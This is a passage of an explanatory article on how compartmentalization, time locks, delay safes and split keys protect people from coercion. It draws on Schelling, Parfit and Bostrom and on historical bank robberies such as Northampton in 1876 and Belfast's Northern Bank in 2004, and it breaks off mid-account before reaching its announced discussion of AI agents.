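# Compartmentalization and need-to-know rules as protection against coercion, from bank vaults to AI agents

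## How being unable to comply can protect someone from threats

Compartmentalization means dividing secrets, or access to valuable things, so that each person has only the part their task requires. Governments and companies mostly use it to prevent leaks and theft, but it can also protect against coercion, because a person who cannot reveal a secret or open a door may not be worth threatening. Banks, armies and resistance movements have all relied on that idea, and developers of AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out tasks for someone) now face a version of the same problem.

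Suppose one of two cashiers in a shop knows the combination of the safe and the other does not. A robber who knows this has a reason to threaten the first cashier, who may open the safe out of fear. He can get only the contents of the till from the second, however frightened she is. But if he cannot tell them apart, he may threaten either one, even though the second cannot open the safe. Which cashier is worth threatening therefore depends on both what each knows and what the robber thinks each knows.

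A *knowledge holder* is a person or AI agent that has a secret, or can give access to something, that someone else wants. A *coercer* uses threats, force or manipulation to make a knowledge holder comply. *Inability* means that the holder could not comply even if willing, while *refusal* means that the holder could comply but does not. The second cashier is not strictly a knowledge holder for the safe, though a robber may well take her for one. Pain, time or a threat to a relative can wear down the will to refuse, but they cannot make someone do what she is unable to do. Inability also leaves her no way to give in if the harm becomes too great.

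Knowledge can endanger people even when nobody wants to extract it from them. *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom's catalogue of ways true information can do harm, describes a "knowing-too-much hazard", the risk that people will be attacked or disliked because of something they know. His fullest example is the death of Stalin's second wife, Nadezhda Alliluyeva, in 1932, apparently by suicide after a quarrel with her husband. Officials attributed it to appendicitis because a suicide could be taken as a rebuke to Stalin's policies. According to Bostrom, the people who had discovered the body were in grave danger because they knew the real cause. He adds that two doctors declined to sign the false certificate, and that a court later sent them to their deaths in a trial that was supposedly about something else.

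Bostrom's other examples are looser. In early modern Europe, a woman's supposed knowledge of the occult or of birth control may have exposed her to a charge of witchcraft. The Khmer Rouge targeted the whole intellectual class for extermination. Some young women have worse marriage prospects if they seem to know too much about sex, and schoolchildren bully classmates who know too much of what the school teaches. Bostrom cautions that dangerous knowledge was at most one cause among several in any large historical episode.

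These cases differ from the cashier's in what the person making the threat wants. A robber who wants the combination needs the cashier alive and talking, but Stalin's officials needed nothing from the doctors except silence. Someone who wants to keep a secret may want the people who know it dead, so being unable to open a safe doesn't protect a cashier from a robber who worries about witnesses.

Bostrom's neighbouring category, the "commitment hazard", fits the cashier's case more closely. It covers cases where new information weakens a person's ability to commit credibly to a course of action. For example, a blackmailer gains a hold over a victim only once the victim learns that the blackmailer has something on him. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A blindfolded driver cannot reliably swerve at the last moment, so an opponent who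 prefers losing to crashing has to give way. This works only if the opponent sees the blindfold.

### Schelling on binding oneself

Thomas Schelling argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that a party to a conflict can gain strength by giving up freedom of choice, because that freedom includes the freedom to give in. Schelling, then an economist at Yale, had come to the idea as a graduate student. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, a one-page memoir from 1993, he recalls that he kept seeing it at work during the five years he subsequently spent in foreign-aid and military negotiations.

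His example is the sale of a house that is worth $20,000 to the buyer, as the seller knows. The buyer wants to pay only $16,000. Announcing that he will go no higher does little, since both sides know he would still gain by paying more. So he bets a third party $5,000 that he will pay no more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000, including the lost bet. That is more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can either take $16,000 or keep the house.

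Schelling says that for the commitment to work, the seller must be able to see it clearly, or the buyer gains nothing by limiting his own options. The buyer must also be unable to undo it, or the seller will wait for him to do so.

The bet may only move the negotiation to a different person, a risk that applies to almost every arrangement for protecting staff. The seller can find the third party, offer that person a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet, and threaten otherwise to sell at $16,000, in which case the third party collects nothing. The buyer has to hope that the third party will be harder to reach or have less reason to concede. Schelling considers this hope reasonable in some circumstances, such as when the third party is far away or when there are so many third parties that dealing with them all would cost too much. He also imagines firms whose whole business depends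 on a reputation for never renegotiating. Similarly, a shop that takes the combination away from its cashiers and gives it to the manager protects the cashiers if robbers know of the change, but the manager then needs protecting.

The house buyer could still pay $17,000, but he would lose his bet. He has made his refusal credible by making compliance expensive rather than impossible. Schelling groups this with cases much closer to real inability, such as an agent whose board has authorised $16,000 and cannot meet again for months. The difference may not matter much in bargaining over a price. It matters more under threat of violence, because a coercer can always try to make refusal worse than compliance, but no amount of pain can make a victim reveal a combination they never had.

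When Schelling turns to extortion he lists refusal, unavailability and inability as separate protections, and his footnotes supply small institutional examples:

- Police officers carry numbered traffic tickets that nobody can erase. An officer who writes down the licence number before speaking to the driver has put the ticket beyond the reach of a threat.
- At Yale, a rule denied instructors the power to change a course grade once they had recorded it.
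- Employers rotate watchmen or assign them in random pairs, which limits bribery and also makes it harder to threaten any one of them.
- Some trucks carry signs that read, "Alarm and lock system not subject to the driver's control."

He includes in the same class the time lock on a bank vault, which prevents anyone from opening the vault before a preset hour. The truck is perhaps the most instructive case because its lock and sign do different things. The lock protects the cargo whether or not a hijacker knows about it. The sign doesn't protect the cargo once a hijacking has started, but it gives a hijacker who reads it beforehand less reason to threaten the driver.

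### When a threat pays

A simple model makes it easier to keep ability and belief apart. It is this reference's own illustration and comes from none of the works named here. A threat pays when

q × s × v > c

Here q is the probability the coercer assigns to the holder being able to comply, and s is the chance that a holder who can comply will give in. The value of the prize is v, and c is the cost of making the threat, including the risk of arrest.

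Suppose a robber wants a prize worth 100, threatening a cashier costs him 10, and four in five cashiers who know the combination would give in (s = 0.8). If q is the chance that this cashier knows it, the robber's expected gain is 80q, which exceeds his cost only if q is above 0.125. If he puts q at one in five, he expects to gain 16 and goes ahead. If he puts it at one in ten, he expects only 8 and does better not to make the threat.

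Refusal has to be very reliable to deter robbers as well as inability does. If everybody knows that the cashier can open the safe, q is 1, and the threat is unprofitable only when s is below 0.1. Robbers would have to expect more than nine cashiers in ten to refuse at gunpoint, which few employers could arrange and most would not want. With q at 1 and s at 0.8, the threat would also be unprofitable if the shop kept less than 12.5 in the safe, or if the police raised the cost of the attempt above 80.

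The inequality does not include the cashier's actual ability. A robber who mistakes the second cashier for the manager will threaten her just as he would threaten the manager, so deterrence depends on what the coercer believes. If deterrence fails, actual inability still protects the secret, because the person threatened cannot give it up.

The easiest way to make someone believe a thing is usually for it to be true. Schelling makes this point about the house buyer, who could have lied about his limit but did better to create a real one that the seller could inspect. A shop could put up a notice falsely saying that its cashiers cannot open the safe, but former staff would know it was false, and in time so would others. If one cashier gave in and opened the safe, that would raise q for every shop with the same notice.

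In Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, an anarchist chemist can walk past the London police without being arrested because he carries explosives and has let it be known that he would blow himself up first. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, quotes the chemist's explanation that the explosives alone don't protect him and that his safety depends on the police believing he would use them. Whether he really would is left open, but it makes no difference as long as the police do not test him.

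Timing matters too. The cost of 10 covers planning the robbery, getting in and risking arrest. Once the robber is standing in front of the cashier he has already paid most of it. If one more threat costs him only 1, the threshold for q falls from 0.125 to 0.0125, and he will press on unless he is almost certain that she cannot help him. A plea of ignorance that would have kept him away the day before may now achieve nothing. This fits Schelling's advice that the time to show disbelief or obstinacy is before the other side has committed itself to the threat. Genuine ignorance may be the best defence of all, he writes, because it is the most convincing, but if the threatener is not persuaded and goes ahead, both sides lose. (Interrogators who simply disbelieve a prisoner are the extreme case.)

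A holder may also be able to comply but unable to *prove* it, which can either protect them or put them in more danger. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, gives the compulsory secret ballot as an example of protection. A voter who cannot show anyone how he voted gains nothing by obeying a threat, and the people who might threaten him know that any punishment would bear no relation to his vote. Deniable encryption, which hides how many keys a set of encrypted files has, can have the opposite effect. *Re: Deniable Cryptography*, a 1998 message to a cryptography mailing list, quotes the programmer Julian Assange's scenario in which interrogators go on beating a woman who has revealed every key she has, because she cannot prove that there are no more. The cases differ because the interrogators see each key she reveals and can always hope for another, while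 the voter's coercer never learns whether the threat worked.

### The victim who takes a drug

*The Strategy of Conflict* also lists ways a person might evade extortion. He could drug his brain, conspicuously cut himself off geographically, get his assets legally impounded, or break the hand with which he signs cheques. Schelling presents these as equivalent in principle, but they are not quite the same kind of remedy. A man with a broken hand cannot sign even if he wants to, while a drugged man may still be able to sign but no longer care what happens to him if he does not.

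In *Reasons and Persons*, a work of moral philosophy, Derek Parfit (1984) used the drug in a famous example he calls "Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery". A man breaks into a house and hears the owner calling the police, who cannot arrive in less than fifteen minutes. He orders the owner to open a safe that contains gold, and says that unless he gets the gold within five minutes, he will start shooting the owner's children, one by one.

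Giving the robber the gold looks like a mistake. The family could tell the police the make and number of his car, so there is a great risk that he will take the gold and then kill them all. Ignoring his threat looks no better, since he may kill one child to show that he means it. The owner has a special drug at hand that makes a person very irrational for a short time, and he drinks some before the robber can stop him. He is soon reeling around the room, telling the robber that he loves his children and asking the robber to kill them. When the robber tortures him, the owner says that it is agony and asks him to go on.

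The robber now has no threat that works, and can only flee before the police come. Parfit notes that the robber also has less reason to kill the owner as a witness, because he is less likely to believe that a man in this state would write down his license plate number. Being unable to open the safe would not have given the owner this second benefit. The owner may still hurt himself or the children while the drug lasts, but he has no gun, and Parfit considers the risk small.

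In the model, the drug leaves q unchanged, because the owner still knows how to open his safe and the robber knows this. But the drug sharply lowers s, the chance that a threat will make the owner open it. By the definitions above this is a form of refusal, though an unusual one, because more pain or worse threats cannot overcome it. It is weaker than inability in that the owner still remembers the combination, so the protection ends when the drug wears off, and a robber with more time could wait.

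Parfit mainly wanted to show that it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally, which he called "rational irrationality". The philosopher David Gauthier replied that the owner's crazy behaviour was in fact rational, because it convinced the robber that threats were useless. Parfit's later essay *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* changes the story to meet this objection. The robber now sees the owner take the drug and already knows what it does. When the owner then burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, this no longer persuades anyone of anything. The drugged state still protects him, but the acts it leads to only do him harm.

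With that revision, the case meets Schelling's two conditions: the robber can see the change, and the owner cannot reverse it in time. According to a note to the essay, it would be even better for the owner only to *appear* insane, but presumably he cannot, because the drug gives people a characteristic look in the eyes.

The same essay has a second story, in which the protection fails. Two people are on a desert island, and one keeps threatening to set off a bomb to make the other his slave. The other escapes by turning himself into someone who ignores all threats. Each can read the other's character, so this should deter further threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first man threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. If the second man really does ignore all threats, he will refuse and die. Parfit uses the story against Gauthier's theory of rational action, but it also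 shows that the protection depends heavily on the coercer paying attention. The defence removes the reason to make threats, but it doesn't help when someone makes one anyway.

### Protecting the secret and protecting the holder

An arrangement can therefore protect the secret but not the person holding it, or the reverse. There are four cases, depending on whether the holder can comply and whether the coercer believes the holder can.

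| The holder | The coercer believes | The secret | The holder's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can comply | The holder can comply | Depends on refusal | Likely target; giving in may end the threat |
| Can comply | The holder cannot comply | Safe while the belief lasts | Unlikely target |
| Cannot comply | The holder can comply | Safe from this holder | Likely target; giving in is impossible |
| Cannot comply | The holder cannot comply | Safe from this holder | Unlikely target |

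The third row is the troubling case, in which the cashier does not know the combination but the robber thinks she does. She cannot open the safe and hope that the robber leaves, as she could if she knew it. Her employer may regard the arrangement as a complete success, since the money is still there.

Being unable to comply makes someone safer only if it prevents enough threats to outweigh the ones it makes worse. Suppose, as an invented figure, that a cashier who cannot open the safe is four times as likely to be injured in a robbery as one who can. The rule then has to cut robberies by more than three quarters before cashiers as a group are safer. If the shop keeps the rule secret, it deters no robberies and leaves cashiers worse off than having no rule.

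Italy tried something similar against kidnapping for ransom. A 1991 law effectively froze all the assets of a kidnap victim and the victim's family, and made it a crime to try to negotiate with the kidnappers. This is Schelling's idea of having one's assets impounded, except that the state imposed it on everyone, publicly and in advance. *The ransom option*, in The Irish Times, cites official figures of 631 people kidnapped between 1969 and 1991, or about 29 a year, and 38 from 1991 until the article was published. The law was probably not the only cause of the decline, because policing and the politics of kidnapping were also changing.

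*Ransom Kidnapping*, an encyclopedia entry by Vannini, Detotto and McCannon on the economics of the crime, concludes that limiting a family's ability to pay makes kidnapping less frequent, but warns of possible unintended effects on deaths and the length of captivity. The benefit goes mostly to people who never learn that they might have been victims. The Irish Times reported that the law could seem like a second imprisonment to families already waiting for someone to come home.

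## Time locks on bank vaults and time-delay safes in shops

American banks also had a kidnapping problem in the 1860s and 1870s, partly because locks had improved. By 1867 the combination dial had become the standard lock for safes, according to *Banks and Burglars*, a 1938 article from New Zealand's Lake Wakatip Mail in the Papers Past archive. A combination lock has no key to steal or copy, and a dial with 100 numbers and four tumblers has 100 million possible combinations. Trying them all at one a minute would take 190 years.

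Burglars turned to the people who knew the combinations. They watched a bank to learn which official set the combination at the end of the day, followed him home, broke in after midnight and threatened to kill him. If that failed, they might burn his feet with a lamp. *Short-lived time lock companies*, part of a collector's history of the trade, explains that many banks were in fairly rural places without telephones or central alarms, so robbers could have the whole night to empty the safe. They left some victims tied up, killed others, and shut others in the vault, where they might suffocate before anyone found them.

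One older precaution was to have an armed guard sleep next to the vault. The guard was sometimes the cashier, according to Mountain Home's *The Wellsboro Bank Robbers* (2016), which put a man who knew the combination within robbers' reach. The bank in Wellsboro, Pennsylvania, had given up the practice years before September 1874, when only combination locks protected the roughly $30,000 in its vault.

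### The Northampton robbery of 1876

The best-documented case is the robbery of the Northampton National Bank in Massachusetts. Cleveland Moffett, in *True Detective Stories from the Archives of the Pinkertons* (1897), tells it from the files of the detective agency that solved it. Around midnight on 25 January 1876, five masked men entered the house of John Whittelsey, the bank's cashier, with false keys. They tied up Whittelsey and the six other people in the house. The two leaders took him downstairs and demanded the keys to the bank and the combination of its vault.

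Whittelsey refused, then lied. When one of the men found a key in his trouser pocket, Whittelsey said it was the key to the bank, but the man tried it in the front door of the house and it turned. Whittelsey then gave them made-up numbers for the outer and inner doors of the vault. The robber wrote these down, asked him to swear they were correct, and told him to repeat them, which he couldn't do. The two men stabbed him in the face with a pencil, choked him, knelt on his chest and held revolvers to his head. After three hours of this, towards four in the morning, he handed over the keys and the true combination.

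Asking him to repeat the numbers was a clever test, but it would also have caught a man who did not know the combination. If he had made one up to stop a beating, he would have been no more likely to remember it than if he were lying to protect the vault. Even a memorised lie would not have lasted long, because two of the gang guarded the household while the rest went to the bank.

The robbers broke the dials off the vault door as they left. The bank had to send to New York for an expert, and no one could see what was missing until twenty hours after the attack. The robbers had taken an estimated $1.25 million in money and securities. Much of it belonged to depositors, some of whom lost everything they had.

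Whittelsey had previously held only half the vault's combination, and a clerk had held the other half. The directors gave him all of it on the advice of a safe company's representative, who was secretly working with the gang. Moffett calls this man J. G. Evans, while the New England Historical Society names him as William Edson and gives the same account of his advice. Bank Note History's page on the Northampton National Bank instead describes a key in four parts, of which the cashier had one, so the exact arrangement is uncertain. If Moffett is right, the gang's accomplice had persuaded the bank to give one man the full combination, which the gang could then get by torturing him.

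The thieves then also relied on one person to keep a secret, because their leader, James Dunlap, trusted nobody else with the hiding place of the securities. Robert Pinkerton, one of the detectives, reasoned that Dunlap would have to tell someone if he were in jail, and in February 1877 he had Dunlap and his partner Robert Scott arrested. They passed the secret to a confederate, "Red" Leary. After Leary was arrested, they threatened to testify against him unless he returned the securities. The bank recovered about $700,000 worth, but according to Mass Moments' *February 28, 1876*, nobody ever recovered the cash.

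Whittelsey's refusal lasted three hours. That September, in Northfield, Minnesota, Jesse James's gang shot an acting cashier dead after he refused to open the vault, according to *Attack on Northfield National Bank* by the OCC, the federal regulator of national banks. Locks that made the right combination useless at night had by then been on sale for two years. With one on the Northampton vault, the robbers there could not have opened it at midnight even if Whittelsey had told them everything. They would probably have known this in advance, because their adviser sold safes and had inspected the vault.

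### How Sargent's time lock worked

James Sargent, a lockmaker from Rochester, New York, made a double lock for two key holders in 1868. In 1873 he built his time lock from lock parts and two kitchen clocks, and on 26 May 1874 he fitted it to the vault of the First National Bank in Morrison, Illinois. *The origins of the S&G time lock*, an account by the vendor Safeguard Safes, says that the lock stayed in use for nearly forty years.

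A vault door of the period had several bolts joined to a common bar, so that anything that stopped the bar from moving held all of them. The time lock sat on the inside of the door, out of reach once the door was shut. *Sargent & Greenleaf, Rochester, New York*, another part of the collector's history, describes the mechanism, which worked like this on an ordinary night:

1. Before closing, a bank officer wound the two clocks to the number of hours until the bank would next open. From five in the afternoon to nine the next morning, that was sixteen.
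2. The officer shut the door and threw the bolts. Inside the time lock, a roller with a recess cut into it now had its solid side towards the bolts and stopped them from sliding back.
3. Anyone who dialled the right combination during the night released the combination lock, but the roller still blocked the bolts.
4. When a clock ran down to zero, the roller turned until its recess faced the bolts. They now had room to move, and the combination opened the door in the usual way.

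The time lock therefore never opened the vault by itself. A federal court in Connecticut explained in *Yale Lock Manuf'g Co. and Others v. Norwich Nat. Bank*, an 1881 patent case, that the time lock and the combination lock both had to release the bolts. A burglar needed the combination and also had to wait for the clocks.

Inventors had been making time locks since at least 1831, but bankers were reluctant to buy a lock that "barred friend as well as foe", in the words of Invention & Technology's *The Glory Of American Locks*. If the clock stopped overnight, a bank could be unable to reach its own money in the morning. Amos Holbrook's model went into two Massachusetts banks in 1858 and foiled a burglary there the same year. He still made fewer than a dozen, according to *A brief history of the time lock industry*. Bankers changed their minds only after a series of robberies in the late 1860s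 in which gangs kidnapped bank managers.

Sargent's second clock eased much of this fear, because either clock could release the bolts if the other stopped. In *Yale Lock Manuf'g Co. and Others v. Berkshire Nat. Bank* (1883), a judge in Massachusetts said the second clock's whole purpose was to prevent a lock-out. A time lock cost about $400, sometimes as much as the safe it went into, and the Yale company charged roughly another $10 a year for inspection and $5 for insurance against the cost of a lock-out. According to *A brief history of the time lock industry*, nobody has ever documented a lock-out with a properly maintained mechanical time lock that had two or more clocks. The words "properly maintained" could exclude some lock-outs, but the record does seem to have been good.

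The first dials went up to 48 hours, but Sargent's company discovered that the springs could not drive the clocks for that long and wrote to the few banks that had the lock, telling them to stop at 46. A bank that shut at five on Friday and opened at nine on Monday would have needed 64 hours. The company introduced a 66-hour version in 1878, and 72 hours became the industry standard in 1886.

A time lock prevented a cashier from opening the vault at night, even if robbers threatened or hurt him, but it gave no protection during the day. Banks advertised their time locks, which met Schelling's condition that the constraint be visible. The locks also made it less risky for several employees to know the combination, since none of them could come back at night and use it.

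### A delay that starts when someone opens the safe

Banks needed a different device against daytime robbery, because they cannot lock away all their money while serving customers. Herbert Stockwell of Los Angeles applied for a patent on one in 1914 and received US patent 1,147,905, *Time-lock attachment*, the following year. Its clock starts when someone takes the first step towards unlocking the safe, rather than when someone locks it, as with an ordinary time lock. A fine wire holds the clock's balance wheel still until the first slight movement of the door or its bolts pulls the wire away. The bolts come free after a set interval, half an hour in Stockwell's example.

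Stockwell also describes how a bank should use the device. In the morning, staff open the safe, put the cash for ordinary business on the counter, and lock the reserve away again with the device set. If a robber demands the reserve, "it will be impossible to comply with his request". The cashier can move the bolt to start the clock and say that he will do everything he can to open the safe, but that it will take at least half an hour. A robber who waits risks capture, because people will come in and the cashier will have a chance to summon help. An honest customer who needs a large sum must also wait half an hour, which Stockwell considered no great inconvenience.

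His cashier agrees to the demand, starts the mechanism in front of the robber and lets the robber decide whether to stay. In the model from the previous section, the delay mainly raises c, the cost of the threat. The robber there expected to gain 80 from a safe worth 100, at a cost of 10. If half an hour in the bank raises his cost to 90, he does better to leave the safe alone. But he can still rob the counter. If it holds 30 in cash, he expects to gain 24 at a cost of 10, so the delay gives staff little protection unless the business also keeps very little money outside the safe.

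Later locks work in much the same way. *Holdup Delay Locks* (Dunckel, 1988) gives the usual wait after the user dials the combination as fifteen minutes, with a range from four to thirty. The user then has two or three minutes to make the final turn of the dial, or must dial and wait again. This limit stops an employee from running the delay once in the morning and leaving the safe ready to open all day.

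Many businesses post signs about their delay locks for the same reason that banks advertised time locks. Some electronic locks also accept a *duress code*, which starts the same wait as the normal code but also triggers a silent alarm, so the person entering it appears to be obeying the robber.

A time delay also makes an alarm more useful, because police rarely arrive before an ordinary robbery ends. In *Bank Robbery and Technology*, Buechler and Leineweber examined 963 West German bank robberies from January 1981 to June 1983, about half of those in that period. Robbers finished within three minutes in 87 per cent of cases. Police arrived during the robbery in only 5 per cent of the 500 cases where their arrival time was recorded. Silent alarms worked better than ones that rang or flashed, because employees hesitated to set off an alarm that the robber would notice.

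### Evidence that delay deters robbers

Robbers raid Canadian pharmacies for narcotics. British Columbia brought in standards for time-delay safes in 2015, and pharmacy robberies there fell by 94 per cent, according to the Alberta College of Pharmacy's *An effective deterrent* (2022). The college, which regulates pharmacies in the neighbouring province, was explaining why it had decided to make the safes compulsory too.

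This is a regulator's before-and-after figure, given without a comparison group or the underlying counts. Regulators also tend to act when robberies are unusually high, and such surges often subside on their own. Alberta's rule, for example, followed eighteen months of rising robberies in Edmonton and Calgary. A fall of 94 per cent would be surprising from chance alone, but pharmacies were also adopting other precautions, and the figure cannot separate the effect of those precautions from that of the safes.

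Alberta cannot yet serve as a second test, because the college published its case for the safes in January and February 2022, before the 1 July deadline for existing pharmacies to comply. In *The impact of a time-delayed safe on security* (2022), the college interviewed Kamal Dullat, who owns a Calgary pharmacy that four masked men had robbed. Results in British Columbia and the United States had given him confidence in the safes, but the article gives no numbers for the American results.

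A British study had a better design and found less. Austin (1988), in *The Prevention of Robbery at Building Society Branches*, a paper for the Home Office, compared sixty London branches of building societies, which are savings and mortgage institutions. In 1985 robbers had succeeded at twenty of them, failed at twenty and left twenty alone. Austin checked a list of features that included alarms, cameras and time-lock safes. Only two things separated the failed robberies from the successful ones:

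- Robbers failed in 19 of 26 raids on branches with bullet-resistant screens, but in only 1 of 14 where the screens were ordinary.
- The public area was empty in 18 of the 20 failed robberies, against 11 of the 20 successful ones.

Building societies told staff behind bullet-resistant screens to walk away from the counter during a robbery if there were no customers the robbers could hurt or take hostage. The robbers then had nobody to threaten. Schelling would have called this unavailability, and it works without a time lock.

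Austin's result is weak evidence against time-lock safes. The sample was small, and nearly all the branches were well protected, so differences would have been hard to detect. More importantly, branches spread their cash among the tills during the working day, so a robber could take a worthwhile sum without asking for the safe. A successful robbery in London cost a branch £2,735 on average in 1985.

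Buechler and Leineweber did not test delay locks either, but their findings bear on any device that staff have to use. Robbers succeeded in 106 of 128 attempts (83 per cent) on banks without physical protection such as bulletproof glass, and in 644 of 820 attempts (79 per cent) on banks that had it. In about 40 per cent of cases, no employee was behind the bulletproof protection when the robbery happened. Staff behaviour seemed to matter more. In half of all cases, staff did exactly as the robber told them, and almost all of those robberies succeeded. Staff behaviour also played a part in 190 of the 202 robberies that failed.

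The study concluded that behaviour is more important than equipment. That may be right, but staff probably stall more readily when the robber looks nervous or badly armed, and such robbers fail more often anyway. Delay locks also blur the distinction between behaviour and equipment, because hesitating and playing for time were among the behaviours that went with failed robberies, and a delay lock causes the same delay without the employee having to be brave.

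### Whether delay provokes violence

Pharmacists in Alberta worried that a robber told to wait would become violent. Dullat had feared that armed men might stay with his staff until the safe opened. Of the London building society workers Austin interviewed, 90 per cent were sceptical about the protection time locks gave. They feared that robbers who could not tell whether staff were bluffing would take their anger out on staff or customers. This is the troubling case from the previous section, in which the holder cannot comply but the coercer thinks she can.

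David Green, an Edmonton police detective, told the Alberta College of Pharmacy that history and evidence showed no escalation with time-delay safes, and that in most cases robbers give up and leave. He gave no injury figures. He argued mainly from deterrence, asking whether a pharmacy team would rather not be robbed at all or have "a pleasant robbery experience". That is a fair question, but it leaves open what happens to staff when a robber stays.

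If the safes caused the whole 94 per cent fall in robberies in British Columbia, each remaining robbery would have to be almost seventeen times as dangerous as before to leave staff worse off. If the safes only halved robberies, each remaining one would have to be about twice as dangerous. A regulator would need to count injuries as well as robberies to know whether staff were safer.

The West German study has the nearest thing to injury data, though for screens and alarms rather than delay. Robbers took hostages in 152 of the 963 cases. Hostage-taking had been exceptional in the 1960s, and the study reports that increased bulletproofing is considered the reason for the change. In 114 cases the robber seized the hostage before approaching the tellers, which suggests a plan to get around the glass. In 34 the robber took a hostage as the situation escalated. But only 53 people were injured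 or killed in all 963 robberies, and Buechler and Leineweber rejected the claim that robberies were becoming more brutal. More than half the cases with injuries involved aggressive resistance by an employee.

That last finding favours Stockwell's script, in which the cashier has no need to resist and can show good faith by starting the clock. Aisha Okasha, another Calgary pharmacist, did something similar without a delay safe when three armed men robbed her. She gave them the narcotics and codeine, but then they demanded a street drug she had never heard of. She could not provide it, so she told one of them to take anything he wanted. He swept what he could reach into a bag, and the men left about three minutes after they had come in. Her inability to provide the drug did not enrage him, perhaps because she had cooperated until then and there was something else to take.

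A small amount of cash or stock outside the safe may therefore help to end a robbery quickly, though it also makes robbery more attractive. In the London branches that had time-delay safes, staff kept most of the money under time delay and only a little in the main safe. Austin explains that this was meant to discourage robbers from forcing their way behind the screens, and so reduce the risk of injury.

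### Open safes and other targets

Delay is a nuisance to the people who use the safe every day, and they find ways around it. Green had visited several pharmacies where the time-delay safe's door was hanging open. "It's not a safe anymore—it's a cupboard," he said. West German bank staff similarly left security doors open and keys in the locks, and tellers opened the bulletproof glass to hear customers better. In 217 of the 718 cases where the bank had a surveillance camera, the camera was not in use.

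Even a safe that is kept closed is vulnerable during the grace period, when anyone near an inattentive employee can get at the contents. A robber who has watched the routine can arrive just as the wait ends. Dunckel advises businesses to keep the safe out of public view and give no clues about the length of the delay. A sign should therefore mention the delay but not its length. Dunckel also suggests a second, ordinary safe for everyday use, which should make staff less tempted to prop open the one with the timer.

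Robbers also adapt. When time locks made it pointless to kidnap a cashier at night, burglars turned to dynamite and then to nitroglycerine. According to the Papers Past article, about twenty of them died learning how much nitroglycerine to use. Some blasts broke the clock in the time lock, so that it ran down at once and freed the bolts. This was bad for banks, but the burglars were now attacking vaults rather than people. By the 1930s better steel had made vaults very hard to blow open, and gunmen held up some 2,200 American banks in ten years, in daylight and with staff present.

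Austin expected similar shifts in London. Robbers deterred by protected branches might turn to smaller branches, to cash on its way to and from the bank, or to taking hostages, and the Home Office had already reported signs of the move to cash in transit. Advertising the precautions could make this worse by telling robbers what to prepare for. When a rule covers every pharmacy in a province, robbers can't switch to an easier pharmacy nearby, and they no longer need to read the sign to know about the safe. A count of pharmacy robberies does not show whether the people who stopped robbing pharmacies in British Columbia went on to rob something else.

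Robbers can also change when they attack. Most of the West German robberies took place around opening or closing time, but 79 per cent of these succeeded, the same as for the rest. In London, robbers occasionally broke into a branch overnight and waited for staff to arrive. A time lock does not protect against this, because anyone who knows a bank's opening hours knows roughly when the cashier will next be able to open the vault.

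## Two key holders: the double lock of 1868 and the Northern Bank robbery of 2004

Five years before he built his time lock, James Sargent tried to protect cashiers by requiring two people to open the vault. His patent of 22 December 1868 describes two combination locks on the same set of bolts. The Hagley Museum, which owns the patent model, quotes him explaining that if two people hold different combinations, nobody can open the door "till those two persons come together". Sargent thought this especially valuable to banks, because burglars sometimes forced the one person who knew the combination to go to the bank and unlock the vault. The two locks would also stop either holder from robbing the bank alone.

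This is a *split key*, which divides access so that several holders must act together. A bank could also set Sargent's locks the other way, so that either would open the door if the other broke. That setting protects against a lock-out but gives robbers a choice of two people to threaten. Linus Yale's double-dial lock of 1863 already offered both settings, according to Invention & Technology.

Inventors disagreed about how much a second holder helped. *Improvement in combined time and combination locks*, a patent from the 1870s, argues that double combinations force burglars to "assemble too many persons for safety". *Improvement in time-locks*, from the same decade, argues that burglars can still force the holders of two combinations or keys to unlock the door. The gang at Northampton apparently saw a second holder as an obstacle, since their accomplice persuaded the bank to do without one.

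A split key deters a robber mainly when he doesn't know whom to seize. He has to identify both holders, seize them and keep them obedient until the door opens, so in the model from the first section, his chances of success with each holder are multiplied together. Suppose again that the prize is worth 100, threatening one person costs 10, and four holders in five would give in. If the robber is only 30 per cent sure that he has picked the right person, he expects to gain 24 from a single-holder vault at a cost of 10, so he goes ahead. With two holders and the same doubt about each, he expects to gain less than 6 at a cost of 20, so he doesn't try. If he knows who both holders are, he expects to gain 64 for the same cost of 20, so he goes ahead.

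### The Northern Bank robbery

In December 2004 a gang robbed the Northern Bank in Belfast, which kept its main stock of cash in vaults at its headquarters in Donegall Square. According to The Irish Times' *Northern Bank official tells of threats to kill wife*, Kevin McMullan, an assistant manager, was due to be the managerial key holder there on Monday 20 December, and his junior colleague Chris Ward the supervisory one. The gang knew who held the keys and seized both men, which suggests that one key was not enough.

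The most complete timeline comes from the prosecution's opening speech at Ward's 2008 trial as the alleged inside man, reported in The Irish Times' *Northern Bank accused changed rota, trial hears*. The case against him later collapsed, so the speech is not evidence of his guilt, but much of the timeline comes from security cameras and the hostages' accounts.

At about ten on Sunday evening, men took over Ward's home in Poleglass, on the western edge of Belfast. His parents, his brother and his brother's girlfriend were with him. The men collected everyone's phones, told Ward to fetch his work clothes and took him away. The others could cook, make tea and go to bed, but they could not leave. The gang arranged for them to contact anyone who might miss them on Monday.

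The McMullans lived in a detached house in the countryside near Loughinisland, about 20 miles from the Wards. Men dressed as police officers told McMullan that a relative had been in an accident and that he had to make an identification. Once inside, they put a gun to his head, tied up the couple and drove his wife away. They knew that he had attended a lecture on kidnapping the week before, and told him to forget what he had learned there.

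McMullan testified that the men threatened to shoot his wife if anything went wrong. They added that thirty years in prison for murder was the same to them as thirty years for kidnapping. If they meant it, killing her would have added little to the punishment they expected, which made the threat easier to believe.

The gang brought Ward to the McMullans' house, gave both men their instructions, and on Monday sent them to work separately with mobile phones. The day then went like this:

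- At noon the two men went in to work, according to The Independent's *Bank robbers posed as police to fool families*.
- McMullan later sent staff home early so that he and Ward could empty the vault, as he told the court in Irish Examiner's *Northern Bank staff sent home ahead of robbery, court hears*.
- At 6.19 pm a camera recorded Ward leaving with a holdall. It held £1.2 million, according to The Irish Times' *Court hears of duty rota swap before bank robbery*. He gave the money to someone at a bus stop and was back by 6.28. Police thought this might have been a dry run to find out whether anyone had alerted them.
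- At 7.05 pm a white van arrived for the first main load, and it left seven minutes later.
- About a quarter of an hour after that, the van came back for a second load. One of the robbers then told the two men they could go.
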